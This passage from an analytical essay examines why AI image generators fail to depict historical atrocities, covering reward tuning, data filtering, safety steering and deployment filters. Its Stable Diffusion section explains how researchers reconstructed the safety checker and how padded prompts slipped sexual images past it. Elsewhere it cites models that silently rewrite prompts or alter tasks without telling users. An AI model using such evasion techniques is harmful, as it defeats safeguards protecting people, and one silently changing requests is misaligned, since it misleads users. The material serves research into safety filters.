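This cause has the best experimental evidence. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared FLUX.1 dev with DanceFlux, a version that other developers had tuned with one reward for general appeal and another for matching the prompt. They wrote 30 neutral prompts and added one of four emotions to each. Another model, BLIP, scored how well the face in each picture matched the requested emotion.

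| Model | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Tuning FLUX.1 dev to produce DanceFlux improved its happy faces but made its faces for the other three emotions worse. DanceFlux often drew a neutral or even cheerful face when the prompt asked for a negative emotion. Both models had the same training before the tuning, so neither filtered training data nor a lack of photographs can explain the difference.

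The reward models have a similar bias. Guo and colleagues tested several of them on pairs of pictures of the same person, who looked happy in one and upset in the other, with a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3, a newer relative of the reward model behind DanceFlux, scored the correct picture higher in only 19 percent of cases for anger, 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness.

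HPSv3 also penalizes photographs that look old or damaged. The researchers collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or similar effects, and had an image model draw a clean version of each scene. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For pictures imitating worn or faulty film, the gap was 13.2 points. Tuning an image model with HPSv3 as the reward could therefore steer it away from the look of many wartime photographs.

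Guo and colleagues did not test violence, so their results apply more directly to images of terrified faces than to images of corpses. Not every tuned model has the problem. Nano Banana followed prompts for negative emotions well, and the researchers say OpenAI's GPT-Image did the same with prompts for deliberately unattractive pictures.

The bias towards attractive faces also seems to be shrinking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared ordinary photographs with faces that 27 systems generated from prompts that did not mention looks. Midjourney's faces scored 0.88 standard deviations above the photographs in version 6 and 0.36 above them in version 8. Three recent commercial systems had no such gap or scored lower than the photographs. Some of the handsome soldiers that Laba and colleagues found came from Midjourney 6.1, so a new test might find fewer.

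In some products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. The language model could change a request for an image of a massacre into one for a sombre memorial without telling the user. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić mention a well-known case in which Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Many observers suspected that the system had added wording about diversity to users' prompts.

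Developers can also add a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. This list replaces the blank caption in the guidance formula, so the program pushes the picture away from the listed items. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) criticizes developers for reinforcing narrow beauty standards with negative prompts. The technique could also affect pictures of war, since a developer might include "mutilated" or "missing limbs" to prevent badly drawn hands, which would also steer the model away from drawing the wounded.

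The table shows which causes each study's design can rule out as an explanation for its own results.

| Study | Data filtering | Scarce data | Tuning | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhortykh and Bareikytė, war in Ukraine | No | No | No | No |
| Laba and colleagues, war in Ukraine | No | No | No | No |
| De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, everyday history | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, FLUX.1 dev and DanceFlux | Yes | Yes | No, this is the cause it isolates | Yes |
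| *Beauty Bias*, 27 systems | No | No | No | No |

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić can rule out prompt rewriting because they ran open-weight models on their own hardware and controlled the full prompt. The two studies of the war in Ukraine relied at least partly on commercial services. Laba and colleagues acknowledge they could not determine whether a company had blocked content in the prompt, during generation or in the finished picture. They identify their version of Stable Diffusion only by the method it used to remove noise, which is not enough to identify its training data.

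## How to tell whether a model refuses or is unable

If an image generator produces an empty field when asked for a massacre, it may never have learned the scene, it may have learned to avoid it, or it may have drawn badly on that attempt. Six tests can narrow down the cause. Most need many pictures, because each attempt starts from different random noise and one failure is weak evidence.

### How much repeated failure proves

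If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, all *n* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures and none shows the event accurately. Setting (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 0.0295, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that *r* is below about 3 percent.

| Pictures generated, all failures | Upper limit on *r* at 95% confidence |
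|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In an earlier example, a model depicted a particular massacre correctly in about 0.7 percent of its pictures of it. If such a model made 100 pictures of the massacre, there would be about a 50 percent chance that all of them were wrong.

The result also depends on who judges the pictures. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 2 percent of inaccurate pictures, there is an 87 percent chance that they will accept at least one in a batch of 100. If the reviewer overlooks half of the accurate ones, the upper limit on the model's success rate after 100 apparent failures rises to about 6 percent.

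Even a very low *r* applies only to the prompts that the tester tried. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports that models can learn an ability well before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh trained small models on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. When they left out every picture with a square in front, prompts for that arrangement failed. But directly adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt produced it in more than half of the pictures. The researchers had fitted the adjustment to examples of that arrangement, so some of the information came from outside the model.

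### Six tests, roughly from weakest to strongest

The table shows what each test should find if only one cause is at work.

| Test | Refusal | Suppression | Inability from a data filter | Too few photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message or picture? | Message | Picture without the violence | Picture without the violence | Inaccurate picture |
| Do milder scenes succeed? | Usually | Usually | Usually | Often not, for this event |
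| Do training captions name the event? | Yes | Yes | Rarely after filtering | Rarely even before filtering |
| How much fine-tuning restores the scene? | None needed | Probably little | Probably more | More, if enough photographs exist |
| Does the scene appear without deployment filters? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does a twin trained on unfiltered data succeed? | Yes, without deployment filters | Only without the suppression | Yes | No |

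*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often image generators reject harmless prompts, counts an error message from a company's API as a refusal. As when Kandinsky blocked prompts, the error message does not show whether the generator could have drawn the scene.

Getting a picture also doesn't prove that a model can depict what was requested. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,050 impossible editing requests, such as drying out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond. No model declined more than 1.7 percent of them. The researchers also read the written reasoning of five models and found no mention of the problem in at least 96.8 percent of each model's responses. In some responses, the model changed the task without saying so, for instance by drying the only pond.

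A tester could start with a mild scene and make each request more violent, asking for a concentration camp's gate, then prisoners behind a fence, then the sick, and finally the dead. If the model fails only at the dead, it has probably either learned the place and period but not the violence, or learned to avoid the violence. The tester could also keep the violence and change the event. If the model draws corpses on an unnamed battlefield but not at My Lai, its training data more likely lacked photographs of My Lai than photographs of corpses. Testing with milder scenes can't distinguish suppression from a data filter, because both can leave those scenes intact.

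If captions in an open training set often name the event, the model had some chance to learn it. But counting captions can mislead. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many pictures a model needs to imitate a face or style. It found that only 60 percent of the images whose captions named a person or style showed that person or style. It also counted 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that name and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". Massacres have variant names too, such as Babyn Yar and Babi Yar.

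The model may also fail to connect a name with what the pictures show. Stable Diffusion imitated one celebrity poorly even though the dataset had 706 images of her. Only 6 of them showed her alone, and Verma and colleagues suspect that the other people in the pictures made it harder for the model to learn what she looks like. If so, crowded photographs of a massacre may also be hard to learn from.

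The training set may contain photographs of an event with captions that never name it. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed details from their captions, the models did little better than chance on those details, even though the pictures still showed them. Similarly, a model could learn what a camp looked like from photographs captioned with catalogue numbers but fail to draw it when a user types the camp's name.

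If a model can depict a scene after fine-tuning on only ten archive photographs, it may have learned most of the scene beforehand, whereas needing hundreds suggests that it had not. This is suggestive at best, because fine-tuning also teaches new things. Creţu and colleagues note that three to ten pictures are enough to teach a model a new person. A fairer test would include a control, such as an event from after the model's training data was collected. If the model needs far fewer photographs for the historical scene than for the control, suppression becomes the better explanation. The tester should also ask for views that the fine-tuning photographs did not show, since the model might otherwise copy them.

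Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can compare its output with the separate safety checker on and off. If the model generates the scene but the checker blocks it, the failure is a refusal. If the model doesn't generate the scene even with the checker off, the checker can't be the only cause.

The comparison works only if both versions are the same. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a Perplexity chatbot model whose compressed version refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the full version would discuss. When asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version declined and the full one began to explain. An engineer confirmed that Perplexity's customers were getting the compressed version. This was a text model, but image models also come in compressed versions.

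The strongest test of a data filter is to train two models that are identical except that only one has its training data filtered, as Creţu and colleagues did with images of children. If only the unfiltered model can depict the scene, the filter caused the loss. If neither can, the cause is probably too few photographs or a weak model.

The tester needs enough pictures from the filtered model and its unfiltered twin to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the unfiltered model succeeds in 5 of 100 pictures and the filtered one in 1 of 100. Two equally able models would split six successes at least that unevenly about one time in five. With 25 and 5 successes in 500 pictures each, equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a thousand.

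Training is the larger expense. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding the threshold for a single person or style by training a series of models would cost about $10 million. Smaller twin models are less expensive to train, but they provide weaker evidence about a commercial model.

### Suppression by safety steering

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) developed a method that suppresses unsafe subjects by changing a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it generates a picture.

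The researchers first had a language model write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, the safe prompt describes tourists at a historic site photographing an empty gibbet cage, an iron cage once used for public punishment. The unsafe prompt asks for a historical depiction of a person dying of exposure and starvation in such a cage. In another pair, the safe prompt asks for a painting of people harvesting rice, and the unsafe prompt asks for one of enslaved West Africans forced to harvest it in South Carolina. A prompt for a historical photograph of segregated water fountains is also classed as unsafe.

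A small network, *T*, then learns to turn the activations for an unsafe prompt into those for its safe partner. Its training minimizes

‖*z*ₛ − *T*(*z*ᵤ)‖ + *λ*‖*z*ₛ − *T*(*z*ₛ)‖

where *z*ᵤ and *z*ₛ are the average activations for the unsafe and the safe prompt. The first term pulls the unsafe activations towards the safe ones. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalizes changes to prompts that are already safe. When someone uses the model, the program replaces each activation *z* with

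*z*′ = *z* + *α* · *C*(*z̄*) · (*T*(*z̄*) − *z̄*)

Here *z̄* is the average activation in that layer, and *α* sets the strength of the steering. *C* is a gate that equals 1 when the activations resemble those for unsafe prompts and 0 otherwise. Some versions have no gate and steer every picture.

For the gibbet pair, this training shifts the model's output from a dying person towards an empty cage. A user who asks for the historical punishment might therefore get a picture of the cage as a tourist attraction. In one published example, a model steered this way replaced wolves at a bloody feast with a peaceful gathering of animals.

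Steering reduced the share of unsafe prompts that produced unsafe pictures from 33.91 to 6.96 percent on Z-Image, a diffusion model, and from 31.74 to 4.78 percent on Infinity, a different type of model. An automatic classifier judged whether the pictures were unsafe, and a picture of an empty cage would count as a success. To check for side effects, Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured how well pictures matched everyday captions, and the scores hardly changed. That check would not detect a loss of historical accuracy.

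Steering can also ruin a picture. An older method reduced the share of unsafe pictures from Infinity to 2.61 percent but made the model's images practically unrecognizable. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that aggressive steering suppresses harmless features and lowers image quality. A garbled picture of a battlefield therefore does not prove that the training data lacked battlefields.

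Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that steering "does not remove unsafe capability". A developer can confirm this by turning the steering off and repeating the prompt with the same starting noise. If the developer suppressed the subject by fine-tuning instead, the comparison requires the version of the model saved before fine-tuning, which outsiders rarely have.

Strong enough suppression can make a model unable to depict a subject. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that steer a model around a concept from those that destroy what it learned. They tested ten objects and three art styles, but not violence. After one method, the erased subject appeared in 4.4 percent of pictures for ordinary prompts, but in 71.2 percent once the researchers searched for inputs that would bring it back. Other methods left much less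 to recover, but did more damage to unrelated subjects.

### Closed systems and their explanations

Users of a closed system usually can't see the training data, the generator's unfiltered output or the prompt after a language model has rewritten it. *OVERT* needed an extra instruction in its DALL-E 3 prompts to stop the rewriting. A company can also change any part of the system between two tests.

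If the service ever returns an accurate picture of a scene from a written prompt alone, outsiders can conclude that the generator can draw the scene, and that any message the same version returns instead of a picture for that prompt is a refusal. Without such a picture, they can't tell refusal from inability.

Asking the chatbot why it failed isn't a reliable way to tell whether it refused or was unable, because the part that generates text may not have access to what the part that generates images has learned. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The descriptions failed 45 percent of the requirements on a checklist, while the pictures failed about 6 percent.

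Researchers trained two open-weight models to draw 600 invented people by name. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but answered multiple-choice questions about those features barely better than chance. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) likewise found that facts edited into one side of a model, understanding or generation, did not reliably carry over to the other.

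None of these experiments asked a chatbot to explain a failed picture, and ChatGPT-5 is no longer current. But they suggest that a chatbot could describe a massacre well but be unable to draw it, or the reverse. If it says a content policy blocked the picture, it may be guessing or repeating a message from a filter.

### What an honest error message would need

To let outsiders diagnose failures, a developer would have to disclose:

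- the categories and thresholds of its training filters, with counts of captions naming historical events before and after filtering
- any fine-tuning or steering against violence, with examples of what it treated as unsafe
- success rates for named historical scenes without deployment filters, with the number of pictures and prompts behind each rate
- the model version in use and the rewritten prompt for each picture.

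Refusals are the easiest failures to report, because the system already records which filter stopped a request. The interface could show "A filter blocked your prompt" or "The system made a picture but withheld it" instead of "I am unable to help". If a steering system has a gate, the interface could also add "This system reduces graphic violence, so the picture may leave out part of the event" whenever the gate opens.

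Inability is harder to report than refusal because nothing in the system detects it. Shi and colleagues made progress on a related problem by training a model on pairs of possible and impossible edits. It declined 93.0 percent of the impossible edits and only 0.8 percent of the possible ones, and it edited more accurately than any of the eight models they tested. Reminding existing models that they could decline worked less well and usually made their edits worse.

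The method would not, however, detect that a model is unable to depict a massacre, because it learns whether a correct picture could exist, not whether a particular model can draw one. A developer would need to train it on the model's own failures and repeat the work for each new version. If the model were unable to fulfill only one request in 1,000, about nine in ten warnings from a detector with the same error rates would also be false.

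A list of tested events would be simpler. If a model had failed in all 1,000 attempts to draw Bergen-Belsen accurately, the interface could display that result beside the picture and link to an archive. For untested events, it could label the picture's accuracy as unknown.

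## Ways to filter without losing historical scenes

While preparing DALL-E 2, OpenAI found that its filters had changed how a model drew subjects unrelated to sex or violence. It had trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

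This pair comes closer to a matched test of a violence filter than the four experiments described earlier. OpenAI reports that prompts for explicit or graphic pictures usually got milder results from the filtered model. But the filters had removed sexual images as well as violent ones. OpenAI gave no figures for violence and didn't mention historical scenes.

### Reweighting the remaining images

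The captions showed the same skew as the pictures. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some of the images left after filtering count more in training. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining photos then show cats. The developer can restore the balance by doubling the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) for each dog photo, which has much the same effect as including it twice.

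Real datasets rarely have such neat labels, so OpenAI estimated the weights with a classifier. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar method on photographs of celebrities. Let *p*(*x*) be how common images like *x* are in the unfiltered dataset, and *q*(*x*) how common they are in the filtered one. Giving each remaining image the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) makes the filtered dataset resemble the unfiltered one.

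To estimate this ratio, the developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets and has it predict which dataset each image came from. For an ideal classifier,

P(unfiltered | *x*) = *p*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

P(filtered | *x*) = *q*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

Dividing the first line by the second gives the weight:

weight(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

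If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In the pet example, dog images get a weight of 1.5 and cat images 0.75, so each dog image counts twice as much as each cat image.

The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every remaining image the same weight, because they had all passed the filter. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. The classifier could detect which broad categories the filter had reduced, but not exactly which images the filter would remove.

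OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. The company also recounted the caption words, multiplying each by the weight of its image. The frequencies of "woman" and "man" were now within about 1 percent of their original values, and most of the other words OpenAI checked had also moved closer to theirs.

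### When only a few photographs survive

Reweighting works much less well for a scene that the filter has almost eliminated. Suppose a dataset of *N* images includes 1,000 photographs of one atrocity. The filter leaves 10 of them and shrinks the whole dataset by 5 percent. To restore the scene's original share, each surviving photograph needs a weight of

(1,000 / *N*) ÷ (10 / 0.95*N*) = 95

The classifier would assign this weight only if it gave a probability of about 99 percent that such images came from the unfiltered dataset. A deliberately simple classifier might instead group the ten photographs with other black-and-white pictures of crowds and give them a weight close to 1.

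A developer could set the weight by hand, but each of the ten photographs would then count as if it appeared 95 times in the training data. This makes memorization more likely, meaning that the model reproduces a training image instead of generating a new one. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a small model on a standard collection of tiny images and repeated 64 of them between 2 and 800 times each. About a third of the pictures it generated (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of the repeated images. In a second experiment, with about 10,000 training images, copies began to appear when an image occurred about eight times.

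In a much larger dataset, 95 copies are a far smaller share, so the risk may be lower. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. By an automatic measure, the model reproduced only 94 training images. Most of those had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, but the study tested only the most duplicated images, so copying may also occur with fewer. Copying is therefore a real risk at a weight of 95, but it is not certain.

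Memorization may also be hard to notice. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that models tend to memorize duplicated training data but still produce new pictures based on the rest. A general test of originality could therefore miss ten copied photographs.

OpenAI's earlier models sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates. For DALL-E 2, the company removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and then found no copied images in a test with 50,000 prompts. Giving some images very large weights during training could bring the copying back.

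A developer could limit the weight to 7, just below the level at which copying began in the second experiment by López Amado and colleagues. But the ten photographs would then have only about 7 percent as much influence as the original 1,000.

Reweighting also can't restore details missing from the photographs left after filtering. If all ten show the present-day memorial at a camp, a weight of 95 teaches the model to draw the memorial.

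Weighting cannot help if the filter removes all 1,000 photographs. Choi and colleagues' method assumes that every kind of image in the dataset the developer wants to match can also occur in the biased dataset, which is not true when a filter removes every photograph of a scene.

To keep such a scene, a developer has to remove fewer photographs or get photographs of it from another source. The table shows how much evidence supports each option.

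| Approach | Evidence | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower filters | OpenAI used them for DALL-E 3 | Designing them to keep historical photographs |
| Written policies that allow history | Researchers tested them on mixed collections of unsafe images | Giving the classifier captions and sources |
| Exempting trusted archives | Indirect only | The approach itself |
| Fine-tuning on licensed archives | Researchers restored or added other subjects this way | Using it for historical violence |
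| Showing the real photograph | Researchers tested it on mixed subjects, and a search company licensed photographs for display | Using it when someone asks for a picture of an atrocity |

### Narrower filters

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This let the company train on more data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who were overrepresented among the images that the sexual-content filter removed.

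The effect on historical photographs was probably mixed. Looser filters should keep more pictures that merely resemble violence or pornography, such as soldiers at rest or women in a refugee column. But OpenAI still removed graphic violence and some hate symbols. Photographs of corpses in a camp may have been no more likely to be kept than before, and a filter specifically for hateful imagery could have removed more street scenes with swastika flags. OpenAI didn't publish how many images it kept or removed.

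### Written policies that allow history

A developer could narrow the violence category further, for example to images that celebrate violence, but the classifier would then need to recognize documentary photographs. One option is to give a vision-language model a written policy that allows historical material.

LlavaGuard, the classifier that Friedrich and colleagues ran on generated images, uses a policy with nine categories, each listing what an image should not contain and what it can (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024). The violence category forbids content showing people planning or engaging in violence, but allows content that discusses "historical events involving violence and cruelty".

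The exemptions have gaps. The nudity category forbids visible genitalia with no exception for historical images, so a photograph of the naked dead in a camp could still violate the policy. It is also unclear how a photograph can "discuss" an event, since it only shows what happened, and LlavaGuard receives just the picture and the policy, without a caption or source.

The larger version of LlavaGuard reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe images) of 90.8 percent. To test whether it could follow a changed policy, Helff and colleagues took images that violated one category, changed the policy to allow everything in that category, and checked whether LlavaGuard now rated the images safe. Judging by their published scores, it did so about 89 percent of the time.

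This test shows that LlavaGuard can follow an instruction to allow all violence. Allowing only historical violence is harder, because the classifier would have to accept a photograph of a liberated camp but reject similar-looking gore.

LlavaGuard seemed to handle images of weapons better than Q16. It rated about 20,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million images unsafe, half as many as Q16 flagged. It placed 36,000 images in its category for weapons and drugs, but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. After inspecting images by hand, Helff and colleagues concluded that Q16 failed to distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. A filter based on LlavaGuard might therefore keep more photographs of soldiers carrying rifles.

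Such a filter is also fast enough for large datasets. The smaller version of LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per image on one data-center processor, so 100 of them could check 100 million images in less than a day.

General-purpose models did worse with the same categories and exemptions. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used an image editor to remove only the offending feature, such as blood or a weapon, from unsafe pictures. This produced 1,510 pairs of nearly identical images, one safe and one unsafe. The best of eight vision-language models classified 73.0 percent of the images correctly. The most common error was to rate both images in a pair safe, and GPT-4o flagged only 39.2 percent of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o would probably keep many historical photographs if used as a filter, but mainly because it would miss so much violence of every kind. These models are now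 old, and newer ones may do better.

Helbling and colleagues changed the picture while keeping the policy the same. To test historical exemptions, researchers should instead vary the caption and source of a single picture. For example, they could pair the photograph of Jesse Washington's lynching with the postcard seller's text, then with the NAACP's.

Giving the classifier captions and sources could help it recognize historical scenes, but text can mislead. OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexual content in DALL-E 3's pictures, and at first labelled the classifier's training images by whether their prompts seemed unsafe. The labels were often wrong, because an unsafe prompt could still produce a safe picture. A web caption may also be false, as with the AI-made pictures of Auschwitz on social media.

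Even a small error rate could let in many violent images besides the historical photographs. In the earlier illustration, the filter removed 99,000 violent images, including 1,980 photographs of historical atrocities. Suppose the classifier recognizes 80 percent of those photographs and wrongly exempts 2 percent of the other violent images. The dataset would regain 1,584 atrocity photographs along with about 1,940 other violent images.

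Exempting historical images would partly defeat the filter's purpose, even if the exemption worked perfectly. A model that learns what corpses look like from photographs of Bergen-Belsen could also draw them in scenes unrelated to history, including ones the developer wanted to prevent.

### Exempting or licensing archives

A developer could list trusted archives, museums and memorial sites and exempt their images from the violence filter. This requires only each image's web address, not a classifier that can recognize history. MONET's developers already used web addresses to remove pictures from stock-photo providers. None of the developers described earlier reports exempting trusted sources from its violence filter.

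The exemption would barely change the size of the dataset, since the 1,980 atrocity photographs in the illustration equal about 0.002 percent of the roughly 95 million images left after filtering. But a model could learn much more from hundreds of different photographs of an event than from ten that are each given a weight of 95.

The developer would have to apply the exemption at every filtering stage, because an archive photograph can also fail the filters for nudity, image size, visual appeal or how well the caption matches. The choice of archives would also create bias. A list of mostly American and European institutions would favour the events those institutions documented, and many archives have put only a small part of their collections online.

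Another option is to license photographs from an archive and fine-tune the finished model on them. OpenAI already used some licensed images to train DALL-E 3. Archives could also provide names, dates and places that web captions often lack. The experiments with children and Sprigatito showed that fine-tuning can restore or add a subject, but they did not involve archives or violence.

A model fine-tuned on a small archive may copy its photographs. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that models trained on more images generally copied them less closely. It also notes that longer training shows the model each image more times, which may have the same effect as duplicates. A developer could reduce the risk by using more photographs and training for less time, but only a few dozen photographs exist of some massacres.

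If a model copied an archive photograph, the result would at least resemble a real photograph. But the user would get it without a credit, perhaps with some details changed, and might assume the model had invented it.

### Showing the real photograph

Instead of generating an image, a system could find the original photograph and show it with its source. This would work even if the generator had never learned the scene. It would also avoid the fabrication that historians and memorial sites object to.

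The system has to decide whether to retrieve a picture or generate one. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023) describes an early model trained to make this choice, using prompts labelled by which method would give the better picture. "The geyser Old Faithful" called for a real photograph, while a statue of Anubis in aviator goggles flying over Mars called for a generated image.

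Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TIGeR*, built a system that both generates and retrieves images, then keeps the one that better matches the prompt. They tested it on 6,000 examples, half of them creative scenes and the rest covering subjects such as landmarks, food, logos, and history and news. On a measure of similarity to the correct image, their best version scored 61.4, compared with 48.8 for generation alone and 50.0 for retrieval alone.

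The system's choice between the retrieved picture and the generated one depended heavily on how it compared them. When it scored them by how strongly the prompt predicted the picture, it almost always chose the generated one, even when the retrieved one was correct. It chose the retrieved picture in less than 5 percent of cases with this method, and in up to 56 percent when it scored them by how well the picture predicted the words of the prompt.

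Retrieval can also return the wrong photograph. The best version of Qu and colleagues' system ranked the correct image first in only 49 percent of searches. That system is now old, and its scores are weak evidence about atrocities because they also cover food and logos. If a user asks for one massacre and gets a photograph of another, the photograph may be more misleading than a sanitized image because it is real. Showing the original caption and a link to the source would help the user notice the mistake.

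Some AI products already have access to licensed photographs. In October 2025, Getty Images (2025) announced an agreement that lets Perplexity display its creative and editorial images in AI search tools. Perplexity also agreed to improve how it shows credits and links to sources. The announcement doesn't mention atrocity photographs, and a deployment filter could still block them.

Other systems search for photographs but use them as references for a new picture. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) explains that Google's model can use images from a web search to draw more detailed scenes.

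*Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a separate model to search the web for facts and pictures and pass them to an unchanged image generator. On 630 prompts about subjects including history, politics and news, the searches raised Qwen-Image's score by about 16 points and that of Google's Nano Banana Pro by about 3. Correct visual details and lettering made up 80 percent of the score, so the gain was mainly in accuracy. However, the paper selected its training and test examples partly for safety, so they may have included little graphic violence.

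*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) reports that for newly introduced subjects, finding a reference is easier than distinguishing the right subject from similar ones and isolating it in a clean picture. This could be even harder for an atrocity, because the reference is a whole scene and a web search may return AI-made fakes.

A reference image could help a filtered model draw a scene it never learned, but the result would still be invented. If a suitable photograph exists, showing it is usually better, unless the user needs a new composition, such as a film storyboard. For events that nobody photographed, the system could show survivors' drawings or later paintings and label them clearly.

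## Filtering the training data compared with filtering at deployment

A developer who wants to keep gore out of an image generator's pictures can remove it from the training data, block it while people use the product, or do both. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful and sensitive material in the training data, and also checks prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images. The table compares the two kinds of filter.

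| | Filtering the training data | Filtering at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Lasts until someone fine-tunes the model on the missing subject | Lasts as long as the company keeps the filter running |
| Precision | False positives can weaken a whole subject for every user | A false positive blocks one request or picture |
| Use of context | The image, and at most its caption and source | The prompt, the conversation, the user's age or account, and the finished picture |
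| Correcting a mistake | Requires fine-tuning or retraining | Requires changing a word list, a threshold or a written policy |
| Visibility to the user | A wrong or bland picture with no explanation | Usually a message, though some systems change the request instead |
| Open-weight models | Every copy starts out with the gap | Anyone can remove the filter |

### Stable Diffusion's removable checker

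Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a checker that blacked out finished pictures it classed as unsafe. The company did not document how the checker worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed the method from the public code. The program compares f(*x*), CLIP's list of numbers for the finished picture *x*, with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept. It blocks the picture if, for any concept *cᵢ*,

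f(*x*) · *cᵢ* / (‖f(*x*)‖ ‖*cᵢ*‖) > *tᵢ*

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the picture matches the concept, and *tᵢ* is the threshold for that concept. Three more lists represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of those, the program lowers the other 17 thresholds, so it blocks more pictures.

The code contained the numbers but not the words they were computed from. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP until the numbers matched, which recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 referred to sex or nudity and none to violence. The three special ones referred to children. The checker let through pictures of a person being killed with blood coming out of his mouth, and of a starving child with broken bones.

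A checker like this would probably pass a picture of clothed corpses in a camp and block some pictures of naked ones. It would more readily block images resembling the 1972 photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phuc, because it lowers its blocking thresholds when it detects a child.

The checker also made strange mistakes. When Rando and colleagues requested pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Users could also get sexual images past the checker by adding harmless details to the prompt. A prompt for a naked man on a billboard above a street worked about half the time, because the rest of the scene moved the numbers representing the picture away from those representing nudity.

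People who ran the model on their own computers didn't need such tricks. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that they could switch the checker off by editing the code. Rando and colleagues concluded that careful selection of the training data is probably much more effective than any output filter, but they did not test this.

### Did filtering reduce misuse of Stable Diffusion?

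Kamachee and colleagues looked for evidence on Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned image models and the pictures they make with them. They compared three generations of Stable Diffusion. Only version 2.x is known to have been trained on data filtered to remove sexual images.

The first three rows of the table are their counts. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
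|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for three sexual terms | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |
| Fine-tuned models tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other fine-tuned models (calculated) | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |

Between versions 1.x and 2.x, the number of NSFW models fell by a factor of about 200, and the number of other models fell by a factor of about 80. Most of the drop in NSFW models therefore reflects that few people built on version 2.x for any purpose, rather than the success of data filtering. Relative to other models, NSFW models became about 2.4 times rarer.

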